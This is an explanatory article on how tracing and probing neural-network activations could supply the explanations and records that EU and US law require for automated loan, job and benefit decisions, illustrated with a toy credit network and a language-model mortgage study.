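# Tracing and probing neural networks to explain automated decisions in law

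## A loan decision inside a small neural network

Neural networks are programs that turn a list of numbers into an output through many small intermediate calculations. A training procedure sets these calculations automatically by adjusting the program until its outputs fit a large stock of examples. Banks, employers and public agencies can use such networks to help decide who gets a loan, a job or a benefit. After a refusal, the law may require the organisation that used the network (the operator) to tell the person refused (the affected person) how their data led to the decision. Researchers have built tools that record the intermediate calculations, alter them, or search them for information. Whether these tools can provide the explanation the law requires depends on what a legal explanation contains and on what there is to find inside a network.

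On the legal side, Doshi-Velez, Kortz and colleagues (2017), in *Accountability of AI Under the Law*, surveyed the occasions on which American law makes human decision-makers explain themselves. The occasions vary a good deal: a judge must give reasons for a criminal sentence, while nobody can compel a jury to explain why it believed a witness. The content of the explanations varies much less. People want to know whether and how particular inputs affected the outcome, and the group reduced this to three questions, of which an explanation should answer at least one:

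- What were the main factors? A family court, for example, must take the child's interests into account, and a prosecutor must leave race out.
- Would a change in one factor have changed the result? This matters most where a piece of information has both proper and improper uses, as race had in American college admissions when the group wrote.
- Why did two similar cases come out differently, or two different cases the same? A bank may rely on income, but it should not rely on it heavily for one applicant and barely at all for the next.

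Doshi-Velez and colleagues thought that an operator could answer all three without looking inside the network. They argued that a machine's explanation need not trace bits, just as a human's does not trace signals through neurons. To learn whether race affected a loan decision, the operator runs the system again with only the race changed and compares the results. This works well when the factor is one of the inputs, but less well otherwise. They conceded that a system can reconstruct age, sex or social class from shopping patterns or health records, so a characteristic nobody entered may still affect the result. Some factors are also hard to vary cleanly. Testing a face-recognition system for sex discrimination, for example, would require a second face identical to the first in every respect except sex. In such cases, the values inside the network may be useful as evidence.

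### Three inputs and three hidden units

Suppose a bank uses a small network with three inputs. An applicant earns 30,000 a year and owes 20,000. The bank enters these amounts in tens of thousands, as income i = 3 and debts d = 2. The third input, n, is the applicant's district, which is 1 for one part of town and 0 for the other. This applicant lives in district 1.

A hidden layer of three units sits between the inputs and the output. It is a stage of computation whose results the bank does not normally see. Each unit multiplies each input by a number called a weight, adds up the products, adds a fixed number called the bias, and passes the total through a simple non-linear function (Jurafsky and Martin, *Speech and Language Processing*, 2024). The result is the unit's activation. This network uses the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, a function that leaves positive numbers unchanged and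 turns negative ones into zero.

| Hidden unit | Calculation | Activation | Weight in the score | Contribution to the score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| h1 | ReLU(i − d) = ReLU(3 − 2) | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| h2 | ReLU(d + n − 1) = ReLU(2 + 1 − 1) | 2 | −1 | −2 |
| h3 | n | 1 | 0 | 0 |

In h1, income has a weight of 1, debts a weight of −1 and the district a weight of 0. In h2, debts and district each have a weight of 1, and the bias is −1. The unit h3 simply copies the district. (A ReLU would make no difference to it, since n is never negative.) The network then combines the three activations with a second set of weights:

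score = 2·h1 − h2 + 0·h3 = 2 − 2 + 0 = 0

Approval needs a score of at least 1, so the application is refused. Engineers call this sequence, from inputs through the hidden layer to the score, a forward pass. The weights and biases stay the same for every applicant, while the activations depend on each applicant's inputs.

The ReLU makes the effect of extra income depend on the case. Without it, the two layers would reduce to a single weighted sum, and an extra 10,000 of income would change everyone's score by the same amount. In this network, for someone with debts of 2, a rise in income from 1 to 2 leaves h1 at zero and the score unchanged, while a rise from 2 to 3 adds two points. An explanation therefore has to concern the particular decision. Doshi-Velez and colleagues point out that one person may be refused because of payment history and another because of low income.

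The unit h3 has an outgoing weight of zero, so it has no effect on the score. The district still affects the score, because n also enters h2. A second applicant with the same income and debts as the refused applicant, but living in district 0, has h1 = 1 and h2 = 1, scores 2 − 1 = 1, and gets the loan. This pair of applicants is a small example of the third legal question.

An applicant in district 0 who earns 4 and owes 3 produces the same activations as the first applicant, h1 = 1 and h2 = 2, and the score is again 0. An h2 of 2 can therefore mean either modest debts in district 1 or larger debts in district 0, so even in a network of three units, one lacks a good name. Jurafsky and Martin show the same effect in a textbook network that computes "one or the other but not both". The inputs (0, 1) and (1, 0) produce identical hidden values because the difference between them is irrelevant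 to that task. They set their weights by hand, and the bank's weights here are also hand-set. In a real network, training sets the weights, and no designer has decided what a unit like h2 should stand for.

### From three numbers to a written application

*Fair outputs, Biased Internals* (Tripathy and Buckmann, 2026), a preliminary draft by two Bank of England researchers writing in their own names, sets out a complete loan decision by a language model. The draft notes that language models are not standard as stand-alone credit models and usually do worse than established methods on tables of figures. But they can work with free text, so lenders may come to use them alongside the older models. The researchers gave Gemma-3-12B, a Google model whose weights anyone can download, a short written application with a name, a credit-score band, an annual income, a loan amount, the ratio of loan to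 property value, and a county. They told the model to act as a mortgage underwriter and to answer with a single letter, A to approve or B to deny.

Gemma is a transformer, the type of network behind nearly all current language models. Jurafsky and Martin (2025) describe the steps in a later draft of their textbook. Software first cuts the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and replaces each token with a long list of numbers. The lists then pass through a stack of layers. Models have from a dozen to about a hundred layers, and Gemma-3-12B has 48. At each layer, two kinds of component add to the numbers in each token's list.

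One kind of component is the attention head, which carries information from one token to another. For a given token, a head compares that token's numbers with those of every earlier token, converts the comparisons into proportions that add up to one, and uses these to take a weighted average of information from those tokens. If a head at the last token assigns 0.7 to the credit-score band and 0.3 to the county, the information it adds there is mostly about the credit score. A layer has many heads working in parallel, each with its own weights. The other kind is the feedforward layer, which handles each token separately and has almost the same structure as the toy network. The textbook version consists of weighted sums, a ReLU, and more weighted sums. In the original transformer of 2017, the list for each token held 512 numbers and each feedforward layer had 2,048 hidden units.

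Every component adds its result to the list instead of replacing it, so the list at any point equals the original token's numbers plus everything earlier layers have added. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls this running list the residual stream. It describes the stream as a communication channel, because the stream performs no calculation of its own and layers affect one another only through what they add to it and read from it.

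After the last layer, another set of weights converts the residual stream at the final token into a score, called a logit, for every token in the model's vocabulary. Tripathy and Buckmann blocked every answer except A and B. The application succeeded if A had the higher logit, and they used the gap between the two logits as a measure of confidence. They examined the residual stream at the final token because heads can draw only on earlier tokens, so everything relevant in the application has to reach the final token before the model can answer.

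The loan decision has the same form as before, with weighted sums, non-linear steps and a final comparison of scores, but it involves far more values. If an application ran to 100 tokens and the stream held 4,000 numbers for each, 48 layers would produce about 19 million values for a single decision, not counting those inside the heads or the feedforward layers. An operator could store all of them and still be unable to explain the decision to the applicant.

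### Why single activations have no ready meaning

In general, none of those values stands for a concept such as "high debts" or "lives in a poor district", which makes the decision much harder to explain.

For the residual stream, part of the reason is that the coordinates are arbitrary. Elhage and colleagues observe that one could rotate the entire stream, adjust the weights that write to it and read from it to match, and get a model that behaves exactly the same but has different numbers in every position. The 300th number in the list is therefore no more natural to interpret than any mixture of the others. A direction, which is a particular combination of many numbers, may carry meaning instead.

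Hidden units in the feedforward layers are more promising to interpret one at a time, because the ReLU acts on each unit separately. But they too usually respond to a mix of unrelated things. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, gives the example of a unit that fires for city names, date formats, programming-language tokens and personal names. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025), a review by some thirty researchers, reports the same mixing in attention heads and concludes that networks do not divide naturally into the parts that engineers built them from.

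The leading explanation is superposition, in which a network stores more concepts than it has units by having concepts share units. Elhage, Hume and colleagues demonstrated this in *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) by training a small network to compress five concepts into two numbers and then recover them. When all five concepts were present most of the time, the network gave the two most important ones a number each and dropped the other three. When each concept was absent 80% of the time, it kept four, arranged in opposing pairs. At 90%, it kept all five, as directions spaced like the points of a pentagon.

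Sharing makes the concepts interfere with one another. Neighbouring directions in a pentagon are 72 degrees apart, so when one concept is present at strength 1, each of its two neighbours appears to be present at strength 0.31, and the other two concepts have readings of −0.81. A bias of −0.31 followed by a ReLU sets all four false readings to zero. But if two concepts are present together and a third lies between them, the third has a reading of 0.62, and 0.31 remains after the bias and ReLU. The scheme works only because such coincidences are rare. A list of hundreds or thousands of numbers has room for vastly more directions that are nearly perpendicular, and most concepts are absent from most texts, so sharing works better as networks grow.

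Elhage and colleagues wrote that it was very unclear what to generalise from their toy networks to real ones. Researchers have observed mixed units in real models, and superposition is the explanation that fits them best, though it may need some amendment. *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* (2026) repeats the basic argument that a network with more concepts than units must use some units for several concepts, but adds that certain concepts have a more complicated shape than a single direction. Either way, a printout of activations does not explain a refused loan, and any label such as "debt" or "ethnicity" that an analyst attaches to part of a network needs evidence.

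### Inputs and outputs, representation, and cause

An operator asked about the refusal could produce several kinds of evidence, which are easily confused. A record of the inputs (3, 2 and 1) and the score (0) establishes what happened. Further runs can add to that record. Changing the district to 0 produced an approval, so the district was decisive for this applicant. Finding this out did not require examining the hidden units.

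Evidence about representation concerns what someone could work out from the activations. The toy network represents the district perfectly in h3, so an analyst given only that number could name the applicant's district every time, yet the score does not depend on h3. A network can therefore represent a property that has no influence on its output. The standard way to look for representation is with a probe, a small classifier trained to predict a property from activations. Sharkey and colleagues point out that probes detect correlations, not causes.

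A hidden value is a cause of the output if the output would have been different had that value been different. By this test, h2 is a cause and h3 is not. Confusing evidence that a unit encodes information with evidence that the output depends on that unit can mislead both defenders and critics of a decision. Suppose the operator finds the district in h3, confirms that nothing depends on h3, and assures the applicant that the district played no part. The findings about h3 are correct, but the assurance is false because the district affected the decision through h2. A critic who alleges discrimination solely because the district is in h3 reaches a true conclusion from evidence that does not support it. The university lecture *Interpretability* similarly divides questions about language models into behavioural, representational and mechanistic ones.

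In a full-sized model, these kinds of evidence can differ widely. Tripathy and Buckmann ran 1,500 pairs of mortgage applications through Gemma. The applications in each pair were identical except for a name that Americans tend to associate with Black or with White people. Approval rates and confidence did not differ between the groups, but in the residual stream at the final token, the average difference between them grew from layer to layer, almost to the end of the network. An auditor would therefore have passed the model on its outputs but been alarmed by its activations. To find out whether the hidden difference could affect a decision, the researchers had to alter the activations. At some layers, an amplified version of the difference reversed most of the decisions they tested, far more readily in one direction than in the other.

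## What the law requires operators to explain and record

European and American law place duties on organisations that use software to refuse people loans, jobs or benefits. Some duties cover the explanation given to the affected person, while others cover records for a regulator or the instructions that a company selling a system must give the bank that buys it. The duties start on different dates, several of which EU lawmakers moved in 2026. None of the provisions mentions activations, so one has to work out what kind of evidence would satisfy each provision.

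### The right to an explanation in data protection law

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) places its duties on the "controller", the organisation that decides why and how to use someone's personal data, which in the loan example is the bank. Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing that has legal or similarly serious effects on them. The preamble's two examples are the automatic refusal of an online credit application and online recruitment without human involvement. A bank may still automate such a decision if a contract makes this necessary, a law authorises it, or the person has explicitly consented. When it relies on a contract or consent, it must let the person obtain human intervention, give their view and contest the decision.

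Article 15(1)(h) of the GDPR requires the controller, on request, to tell a person that it makes automated decisions and to provide "meaningful information about the logic involved", along with the significance and likely consequences for that person. The controller normally has one month to reply. Articles 13 and 14 require the same information without a request, around the time the controller obtains the data. Usually no decision has been made by then, so the information can only be general.

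Article 22 covers only decisions based "solely" on automated processing. If a loan officer really weighs each application and uses the network's output only as advice, the article does not apply, and the bank can argue that it need not explain the network's logic.

Credit agencies also once seemed to escape the duty to explain. An agency computes a score, but it is the lender that refuses the credit, without knowing how the agency reached the score. In December 2023, in a case about the German agency SCHUFA, the EU's highest court, the Court of Justice, held that computing the score is itself an automated decision if the lender draws strongly on it. The duty to explain can therefore fall on the company that has the information.

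### The refused phone contract

The Court of Justice of the European Union's *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025) is the leading judgment on what the explanation must contain. A phone company refused a €10-a-month mobile contract to a woman the judgment calls CK, because an automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet Austria had found her creditworthiness insufficient. CK complained to the Austrian data protection authority, which ordered the agency to explain the logic of the assessment. The agency challenged the order, citing trade secrecy, and lost in October 2019. The agency had told CK her score and that it gave certain socio-demographic data "equal weighting", but the Austrian court found that this did not enable her to understand how the score was produced.

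CK then tried to have the ruling enforced. The City of Vienna, which was responsible for enforcement, decided that the agency had done enough, although it had given her nothing new since the ruling. CK took the city to the Vienna Administrative Court, which appointed an expert to say what the agency owed her. The expert listed four items as a minimum:

- the personal data behind each factor, such as date of birth, address and sex;
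- the mathematical formula that produced the score;
- the value CK received for each factor;
- the ranges within which different data earn the same value.

The expert also wanted CK to receive a list of scores the agency had produced with the same rule in the six months before and after hers, so that she could check what the agency told her. The Vienna court had good reason to want a check, because the information CK had received said her credit standing was very good, while the refusal was based on an assessment that she could not pay ten euros a month.

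The Vienna court referred the matter to the Court of Justice of the European Union, which ruled on 27 February 2025 that someone in CK's position has a right to an explanation of the "procedure and principles actually applied" in using her data to reach the result. The Court first compared translations of the GDPR. The Dutch version uses "useful" information and the Romanian "relevant" information, and the Court treated these meanings as complementary. It then considered the purpose of the right. People cannot effectively contest a decision without understanding the reasons for it, so the explanation must be good enough to let them do so. The Court added that the complexity of the operations does not relieve the controller of this duty, so a bank that uses a neural network cannot answer a request by saying that nobody understands the model.

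An operator also cannot simply hand over the model. The Court held that neither a complex mathematical formula nor a detailed description of every step would satisfy the GDPR, since neither is concise and intelligible. The table of hidden units for the toy bank would fail this standard, even though it is complete and correct. A printout of the millions of values in a language model would fall even further short. The Vienna expert's formula might help a specialist check the agency's account, but it could not serve as the explanation.

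The Court suggested that, for profiling of this kind, the Vienna court could find it sufficient to tell CK how far a change in her data would have led to a different result. The toy bank could easily do this. With everything else unchanged, the network would have approved its applicant's loan at an income of 35,000 instead of 30,000, with debts of 16,600 instead of 20,000, or at an address in district 0. The bank can find these figures by rerunning the network with different inputs, as Doshi-Velez and colleagues proposed in 2017, and it doesn't need to look at h1, h2 or h3.

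But the Court did not say which changes the controller must report. The toy bank could tell its applicant about income and debts and leave out the district, and every statement in its letter would be true. It could also report a change that no applicant can make, such as being ten years older. With a written application, it is also hard to decide what counts as a change in the person's data, because a sentence can be reworded in countless ways. The Court of Justice of the European Union's press release on the case, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), is a non-binding summary and uses similarly cautious wording, stating that giving such variations "could in particular be appropriate".

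The Court held that if the Vienna court established a mismatch between the good score CK had received and the bad one behind the refusal, the agency must explain how it had reached the "actual" result. This requirement may prove more demanding than the rest of the ruling, because a clear account of some other calculation will not meet it. Researchers who study explanations of neural networks use the term "faithfulness" for how well an explanation matches what the network actually computed. An operator that fits a simple model to a complicated one and explains the simple one runs a legal risk wherever the two give different results.

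Still, the Court gave CK no way to test for herself whether an explanation was faithful. It did not adopt the expert's list, and it treated checks on the accuracy of the input data as a separate matter under Article 15. A controller that claims trade secrecy must give the material to the authority or court, which decides how much the person may see. Internal evidence might help when such an authority doubts an operator's account, but the Court did not discuss it.

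### What the AI Act requires for records and oversight

The EU's AI Act of 2024 regulates AI systems as products and places its heaviest duties on those it classes as high-risk. The high-risk systems listed in Annex III include those for judging creditworthiness (but not for detecting financial fraud), selecting job applicants, and deciding who qualifies for essential public benefits. In this section, "operator" still means the organisation using the network, which the Act calls the "deployer". The Act uses "operator" for everyone in the supply chain, including the provider and the distributor. Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, which entered into force in July 2026, amended the Act. *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a marked-up version by the law firm Osborne Clarke, sets out the amended articles.

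Article 12 requires high-risk systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The logs must help identify risks and substantial modifications, help the provider monitor the system after sale, and help the operator monitor it in use. Article 12 does not list explaining a decision to the person concerned as a purpose of the logs. For remote biometric identification, such as picking faces out of a crowd, it also sets minimum contents for the logs, including the start and end of each use, the database searched, the input that led to a match, and the people who verified the result. It sets no minimum contents for credit scoring or recruitment logs.

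Article 12 requires logs of events and does not mention activations or other intermediate values. A bank's log might show which version of the system refused an application and when. Such a log could arguably comply even if nobody could reconstruct the decision from it.

Article 19 requires providers to keep the logs they control, and Article 26(6) requires the same of operators. The retention period must suit the system's purpose and last at least six months, unless other law, particularly data protection law, provides otherwise. Financial institutions subject to EU rules on internal governance keep the logs with their other regulatory records. Six months is short for a contested case. More than five years passed between CK's victory in the Austrian court and the judgment in Luxembourg.

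Article 13 requires the provider to design the system so that the operator can interpret its output and use it appropriately. The provider must also supply instructions that cover the accuracy the operator can expect, known risks, how to collect and interpret the logs, and, where appropriate, the system's performance for particular groups of people. "Where applicable", the instructions must also describe what the system can do to provide information relevant to explaining its output. A provider whose system has no explanation function has nothing to describe here, but the general duty of transparency still applies to it.

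Article 14 comes closest to requiring tools for interpreting a network. The provider must supply the system in a form that enables the operator's overseers to interpret its output correctly, "taking into account, for example, the interpretation tools and methods available" (paragraph 4, point c). A display in a bank's software showing how much income, debts and district contributed to each refusal would be such a tool, and in principle a probe could be too. But the Act mentions tools only as an example, and the whole paragraph applies "as appropriate and proportionate". The paragraph also requires that overseers be able to stay alert to automation bias, the tendency to rely too heavily on what a machine recommends, and to disregard or reverse the output. An inaccurate tool could make this harder, because a loan officer who sees a list of plausible reasons may well be less inclined to question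 the refusal than one who sees only a score.

The most detailed technical account goes to the authorities. Before placing a high-risk system on the market, the provider must write technical documentation, and it must keep this for ten years after the system enters the market. Annex IV, point 2, lists what the documentation has to say about the system and its development:

- the general logic of the system, the main design choices and the reasons for them;
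- the goal that the provider built the system to pursue, and "the relevance of the different parameters";
- the architecture, and how the software components feed into one another;
- where the training data came from, and how the provider selected, labelled and cleaned them;
- an assessment of the measures for human oversight, including technical measures that help operators interpret outputs;
- the tests, with measures of accuracy and of potentially discriminatory impacts, and test logs that those responsible have dated and signed.

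The phrase about the relevance of parameters is hard to apply to neural networks, because engineers use "parameters" for the weights and biases, and even a medium-sized language model has billions of them. Nobody could state the relevance of each, so a provider will presumably describe the main inputs or design settings instead. Article 11 and Annex IV give an affected person no right to this documentation, which covers how the provider designed and tested the system but not the reasons for any individual refusal.

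The Act lets outsiders examine the model itself in one situation, when a high-risk system needs approval from an independent assessor, known as a notified body. Under Annex VII, the assessor may obtain access to the trained model, including its relevant parameters, only after it has exhausted all other reasonable means and found them insufficient. Among the uses in Annex III, only biometric systems currently go to such an assessor, according to the preamble of the amending regulation. Providers of credit, recruitment and benefits systems assess their own compliance.

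### The explanation under Article 86, and when it applies

Article 86 gives people a right to an explanation from an operator that makes a decision about them based on the output of a system listed in Annex III. The operator must provide "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role in the decision-making procedure and the main elements of the decision. The right applies only if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects and the person considers that it has harmed their health, safety or fundamental rights. Systems for critical infrastructure are exempt, and Article 86 sets no deadline for the reply.

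The right in Article 86 is wider than the GDPR's in one important respect, since it also covers decisions that are not fully automated. A loan officer who refuses an application because of a network's score has made a decision on the basis of its output, so the applicant can ask for an explanation. But Article 86 applies only where other EU law does not already provide the same right. After *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*, a fully automated credit refusal will mostly fall under the GDPR, so Article 86 should matter most for decisions that people make with a machine's help. In those decisions, "the role of the AI system" depends partly on office practice. To describe that role accurately, a bank would need to know how often its officers depart from the score and what else they consider, which it could not learn by examining the network.

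Under the amended Article 113, the AI Act applies in general from 2 August 2026. Sections 1, 2 and 3 of Chapter III, which contain the requirements for high-risk systems, apply to the uses in Annex III only from 2 December 2027. The delay covers Articles 12, 13, 14, 19 and 26, as well as the documentation in Annex IV. According to the preamble on EUR-Lex, lawmakers postponed these duties because technical standards were late and member states had not set up their authorities in time.

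Article 86 is outside Chapter III and is not named in any of the exceptions in Article 113, so it has applied since 2 August 2026. The Future of Privacy Forum's *EU AI Act Implementation Timeline* confirms that the amendment did not change this general date. According to *EU AI Act Amendments Enter into Force*, by the law firm Steptoe, duties that the amendment did not specifically address keep their original dates.

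Few people, however, are likely to be able to use Article 86 before December 2027. The right concerns "high-risk" systems, and the rules that classify systems as high-risk are in Section 1 of Chapter III, which does not yet apply. A bank could argue that no system has that legal status until it does. The applicant could reply that Article 86 refers to systems "listed in Annex III", and that this list is already published.

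The transitional rule in Article 111(2) is a bigger obstacle. In Osborne Clarke's version, the Act will apply to existing high-risk systems only if their design changes significantly after the high-risk rules begin. The provision refers to "this Regulation", with no exception for Article 86, and the "operators" it protects include organisations that use a system. On a literal reading, a bank would not have to give an Article 86 explanation for any system that was on the market before 2 December 2027 and has not changed significantly since. Every system now in use would qualify. The preamble extends the protection to later units of the same type and model if at least one unit was lawfully on the market before that date.

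An applicant might answer that the preamble is about selling and certifying products, and that lawmakers gave no sign of wanting to suspend an individual's right. Either interpretation is arguable. Providers and operators of systems intended for public authorities must in any case comply by 2 August 2030, and the GDPR applies throughout.

### Refusal notices and state rules in the United States

The United States has no general federal right to an explanation of an automated decision, but Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, requires lenders to explain credit refusals. A lender must notify an applicant of its decision within 30 days of receiving a complete application. If it refuses credit, it must state the specific principal reasons or tell the applicant that they have 60 days to ask for them. Saying only that the applicant failed to reach a qualifying score,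 or that the refusal followed from the lender's internal standards, is not enough. Lenders must generally keep the records of a consumer application for 25 months.

The official commentary on Regulation B requires the reasons to describe factors that the lender actually considered or scored. This resembles the European requirement to explain what the controller "actually applied", but the commentary otherwise requires less. The lender does not have to say how or why a factor counted against the applicant, so "length of residence" can be a sufficient reason. The lender also does not have to say what would have changed the result, and the commentary suggests that more than four reasons are unlikely to help.

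Finding the principal reasons is simple for a traditional scorecard, which awards separate points for each factor. Under one method the commentary accepts, the lender compares the applicant's points on each factor with the average among applicants who only just passed, and reports the factors with the largest shortfalls. The toy network has no separate points to compare, because debts and district are mixed in h2 and the benefit of extra income depends on the level of debt. A lender with such a model needs a rule for dividing the result among the inputs, and different rules can produce different principal reasons.

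In circulars of 2022 and 2023, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, the federal regulator, said that lenders must give specific reasons even when an algorithm is too complicated to understand. The Bureau withdrew 67 guidance documents in May 2025. Whatever weight the circulars now carry, the duty to give specific reasons comes from the statute and Regulation B, which a withdrawal of guidance does not change. In November 2025 the Bureau proposed amending Regulation B, chiefly to end discrimination claims that rest only on a practice's unequal effects, but it proposed no changes to the rules on refusal notices.

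At the end of 2025, two states had broader rules pending. California's privacy regulator had completed regulations for businesses that use automated technology to replace, or substantially replace, human judgement in significant decisions, including those on lending, housing and employment. From 1 January 2027, a consumer can ask such a business why it used the technology, how the technology processed their information to produce an output about them, and what the outcome was. California's privacy law exempts much of the data that banks collect under federal financial privacy law, so many loan applicants will gain little from these regulations. Separate California rules on employment discrimination, in force since October 2025, require employers to keep data from automated decision systems for four years.

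Colorado's 2024 AI law required operators to tell people who receive an adverse decision the principal reasons for it, how and how much the system contributed, and the type and source of the data. It also gave people a chance to correct wrong data and to appeal, with human review where feasible. In August 2025 the legislature postponed the law's effective date from 1 February 2026 to 30 June 2026. The legislature could have amended the law in the regular session before the new date, so operators should check the current statute before relying on the 2024 wording.

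### Duties and the evidence they could call for

None of these duties requires an operator or provider to store activations, run a probe or alter a hidden layer. In most cases, recording the inputs, output and model version, and being able to run that version again, would be enough to produce the explanation. Looking inside the network becomes useful when somebody disputes that the stated reasons are the real ones, or when the suspected factor, such as ethnicity, was never an input and so cannot be changed in a rerun. The table describes the two state laws as they stood at the end of 2025.

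| Duty | Who owes it to whom | Start | Technical evidence it could call for |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 15(1)(h) | Controller to affected person, on request | In force | Data used, reruns with changed data, and a check of faithfulness if there is a dispute |
| AI Act, Articles 12, 19 and 26(6) | Provider builds in logging; provider and operator keep logs | 2 December 2027 | Event logs; no activations |
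| AI Act, Article 13 | Provider to operator | 2 December 2027 | Test results, instructions, and a description of any explanation function |
| AI Act, Article 14(4)(c) | Provider to the operator's overseers | 2 December 2027 | Available interpretation tools, such as attribution scores |
| AI Act, Annex IV, point 2 | Provider to authorities | 2 December 2027 | Design description, data history and signed test reports |
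| AI Act, Article 86 | Operator to affected person | 2 August 2026, with doubtful reach before December 2027 | Main factors in the decision, and records of how staff used the output |
| Regulation B | Lender to applicant | In force | A ranking of the factors that lowered the score |
| California privacy regulations | Business to consumer, on request | 1 January 2027 | An account of how the system processed the person's data |
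| Colorado's law of 2024 | Operator to affected person | 30 June 2026, subject to later amendment | Principal reasons, and the system's contribution to the decision |

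## Recording a decision so that it can be examined later

A bank can rerun a disputed decision only if it kept the right material when it made the decision. Doshi-Velez and colleagues observe that people usually demand an explanation when they suspect an error, for instance when a lender refuses an applicant without checking the credit report. Such suspicions may arise months or years later, so the bank has to record every decision without knowing which ones people will contest. It can keep an event log, a replay record or saved activations. When a language model processes a long application, the saved activations can take up several hundred thousand times as much space as an event log entry.

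### Event logs, replay records and saved activations

An event log lists what happened and when. A bank's log might show that application 4071 arrived at 14:02, that version 3.2 of the model returned a refusal, and that a loan officer confirmed the refusal at 14:10. The bank can prove from this which system it used and who was involved, but it can't work out which factors mattered, because the log contains neither the applicant's details nor any means of varying them.

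A replay record contains everything that someone needs to run the same computation again. For the toy network, that means the three inputs and the weights and biases. For a language model the list is longer:

- the exact text that the model received, including the template into which the bank's software inserted the applicant's details, and any documents that the software retrieved and added;
- the exact version of the model;
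- the settings, such as which answers the software allowed, and the random seed;
- the software versions, the type of processor and the numerical precision;
- the output, with the scores behind it.

Most of these details are easy to lose. Staff reword templates and update lending policies, and a rerun with the new wording tests a different decision. Model names can also be ambiguous. The *Gemma 3 Technical Report* (2025) and the *Gemma 4 Technical Report* (2026) each describe a 12B model, so an entry that reads "Gemma 12B" fits two different networks. Recording a cryptographic hash of the weights file is safer. A program computes this short code from the file, and changing even one bit of the file produces a different code. The seed is the number from which the software generates its "random" choices. It matters when the software picks each token by a weighted random draw instead of always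 taking the one with the highest score, because the same seed should give the same draws.

A replay record is enough to rerun the decision with changed data, as described earlier. To explain why a neighbour with similar finances got the loan, the bank also needs the neighbour's record in the same form.

Saved activations are copies of the intermediate values from the original run. The toy bank would store h1 = 1, h2 = 2 and h3 = 1 along with the refusal. An investigator can study these values even if nobody can repeat the run, or compare them with the values from a replay to check whether the replay reproduced the original.

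### How software copies activations

The software running a network normally discards each activation once later layers have used it. To keep one, a programmer attaches a hook, a small function tied to a particular point in the network. Each time a forward pass reaches that point, the software passes the current activation to the hook, which saves a copy. Researchers also use hooks to change activations and test what they do.

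TransformerLens, an open-source library for research on language models, gives every such point a standard name. One command runs the model and returns its output with a labelled collection of activations, and the user can select any of them by name, such as the residual stream after layer 20. *NNsight*, also an open-source library, works on the model's existing code. The user writes instructions naming the activations to save, and NNsight carries them out during the forward pass, either on the user's own machine or on a remote server that hosts the model.

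An operator who wants to use such copies as evidence should check that they come from the same computation as the decision. *In-Context Learning Amplifies a Latent Symbolic Circuit* (2026) describes experiments on three models loaded through the TransformerLens library. In all three, several attention heads share some of their weights. TransformerLens duplicates the shared weights for each head so that researchers can number the heads the same way in every model. The library therefore runs a rearranged version of the model, though the output should be the same apart from rounding. A bank that records activations this way should confirm that the rearranged version gives the same answers as the model that handles real applications.

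Operators can also record a model's internal values in the software that serves live requests. In *TOPLOC*, Ong, Di Ferrante and colleagues (2025) attached a hook to vLLM, a widely used program for running language models on servers, and copied the largest values from the last layer. But an operator that rents a model over the internet usually cannot attach hooks.

### What each level costs to store

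Gemma-3-12B, the model in the Bank of England researchers' mortgage experiment, has 48 layers and a residual stream 3,840 numbers wide, according to *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth* (2026). In the usual 16-bit formats, each number takes two bytes. Saving the stream after every layer therefore costs

48 × 3,840 × 2 = 368,640 bytes per token,

or about 0.37 megabytes. An application of 1,000 tokens takes 0.37 gigabytes, and a million such applications take about 370 terabytes. This leaves out the hidden units inside the feedforward layers. Gemma has 15,360 of them per layer, four times the width of the stream, and saving them too would bring the total for a million decisions to roughly 1,840 terabytes.

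The activations from 67 applications take more space than the model itself. The *Gemma 3 Technical Report* lists parameter counts that add up to 12.2 billion, or about 24 gigabytes at two bytes each, and the bank needs only one copy of the weights for each version it uses. A thousand tokens of English is about 4,000 characters, or four kilobytes, so a replay record with its settings and scores should fit in ten kilobytes.

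| Record | Per decision of 1,000 tokens | For a million decisions |
|---|---|---|
| Event log | Under 1 kilobyte | Under 1 gigabyte |
| Replay record | About 10 kilobytes | About 10 gigabytes, plus 24 for each version of the model |
| Residual stream, final token only | 0.37 megabytes | 0.37 terabytes |
| Residual stream, every token | 0.37 gigabytes | 370 terabytes |

Saving activations for only the final token cuts storage a thousandfold. An investigator can use them to find out what information had reached the point of decision, as Tripathy and Buckmann did, but can't trace where in the application that information came from.

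A successful replay regenerates all these values, including any the bank didn't think to save. Routinely saving activations is therefore worthwhile mainly where a replay might fail.

### Why a replay can give a different answer

Computers store most activations in floating point, a form of scientific notation with a fixed number of digits. Suppose a computer keeps three digits and adds 1,230, 4 and 4. If it starts from the left, 1,230 plus 4 is 1,234, which it rounds to 1,230, and the second 4 is lost in the same way. If it adds the two 4s first, it gets 8, and 1,230 plus 8 is 1,238, which it rounds to 1,240. If a loan required a score of 1,235, the order of addition would determine whether it was approved. The same effect can occur in real networks. Many language models run in bfloat16, which keeps fewer than three decimal digits, although processors usually carry more while adding. Every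 hidden unit in Gemma's feedforward layers sums 3,840 products.

A graphics processor can multiply the same two large tables of numbers a thousand times and get exactly the same result each time. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, which the AI company Thinking Machines published in September 2025, cites this in arguing that chance does not explain the order of addition in a language model's forward pass. Engineers often blame chance because the processor has many cores working in parallel, and if each adds its part to the total as soon as it finishes, the order varies from run to run.

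They trace the variation to the server's workload. A server processes requests from many users together in batches. When a batch is large, each core computes whole sums by itself. A small batch would leave some cores idle, so the software splits each sum among several cores and combines the partial totals, which changes the order of addition. An applicant's activations can therefore depend slightly on how many other people were using the server at that moment. To repeat the run exactly, the bank would have to recreate the batch, which an ordinary log does not describe.

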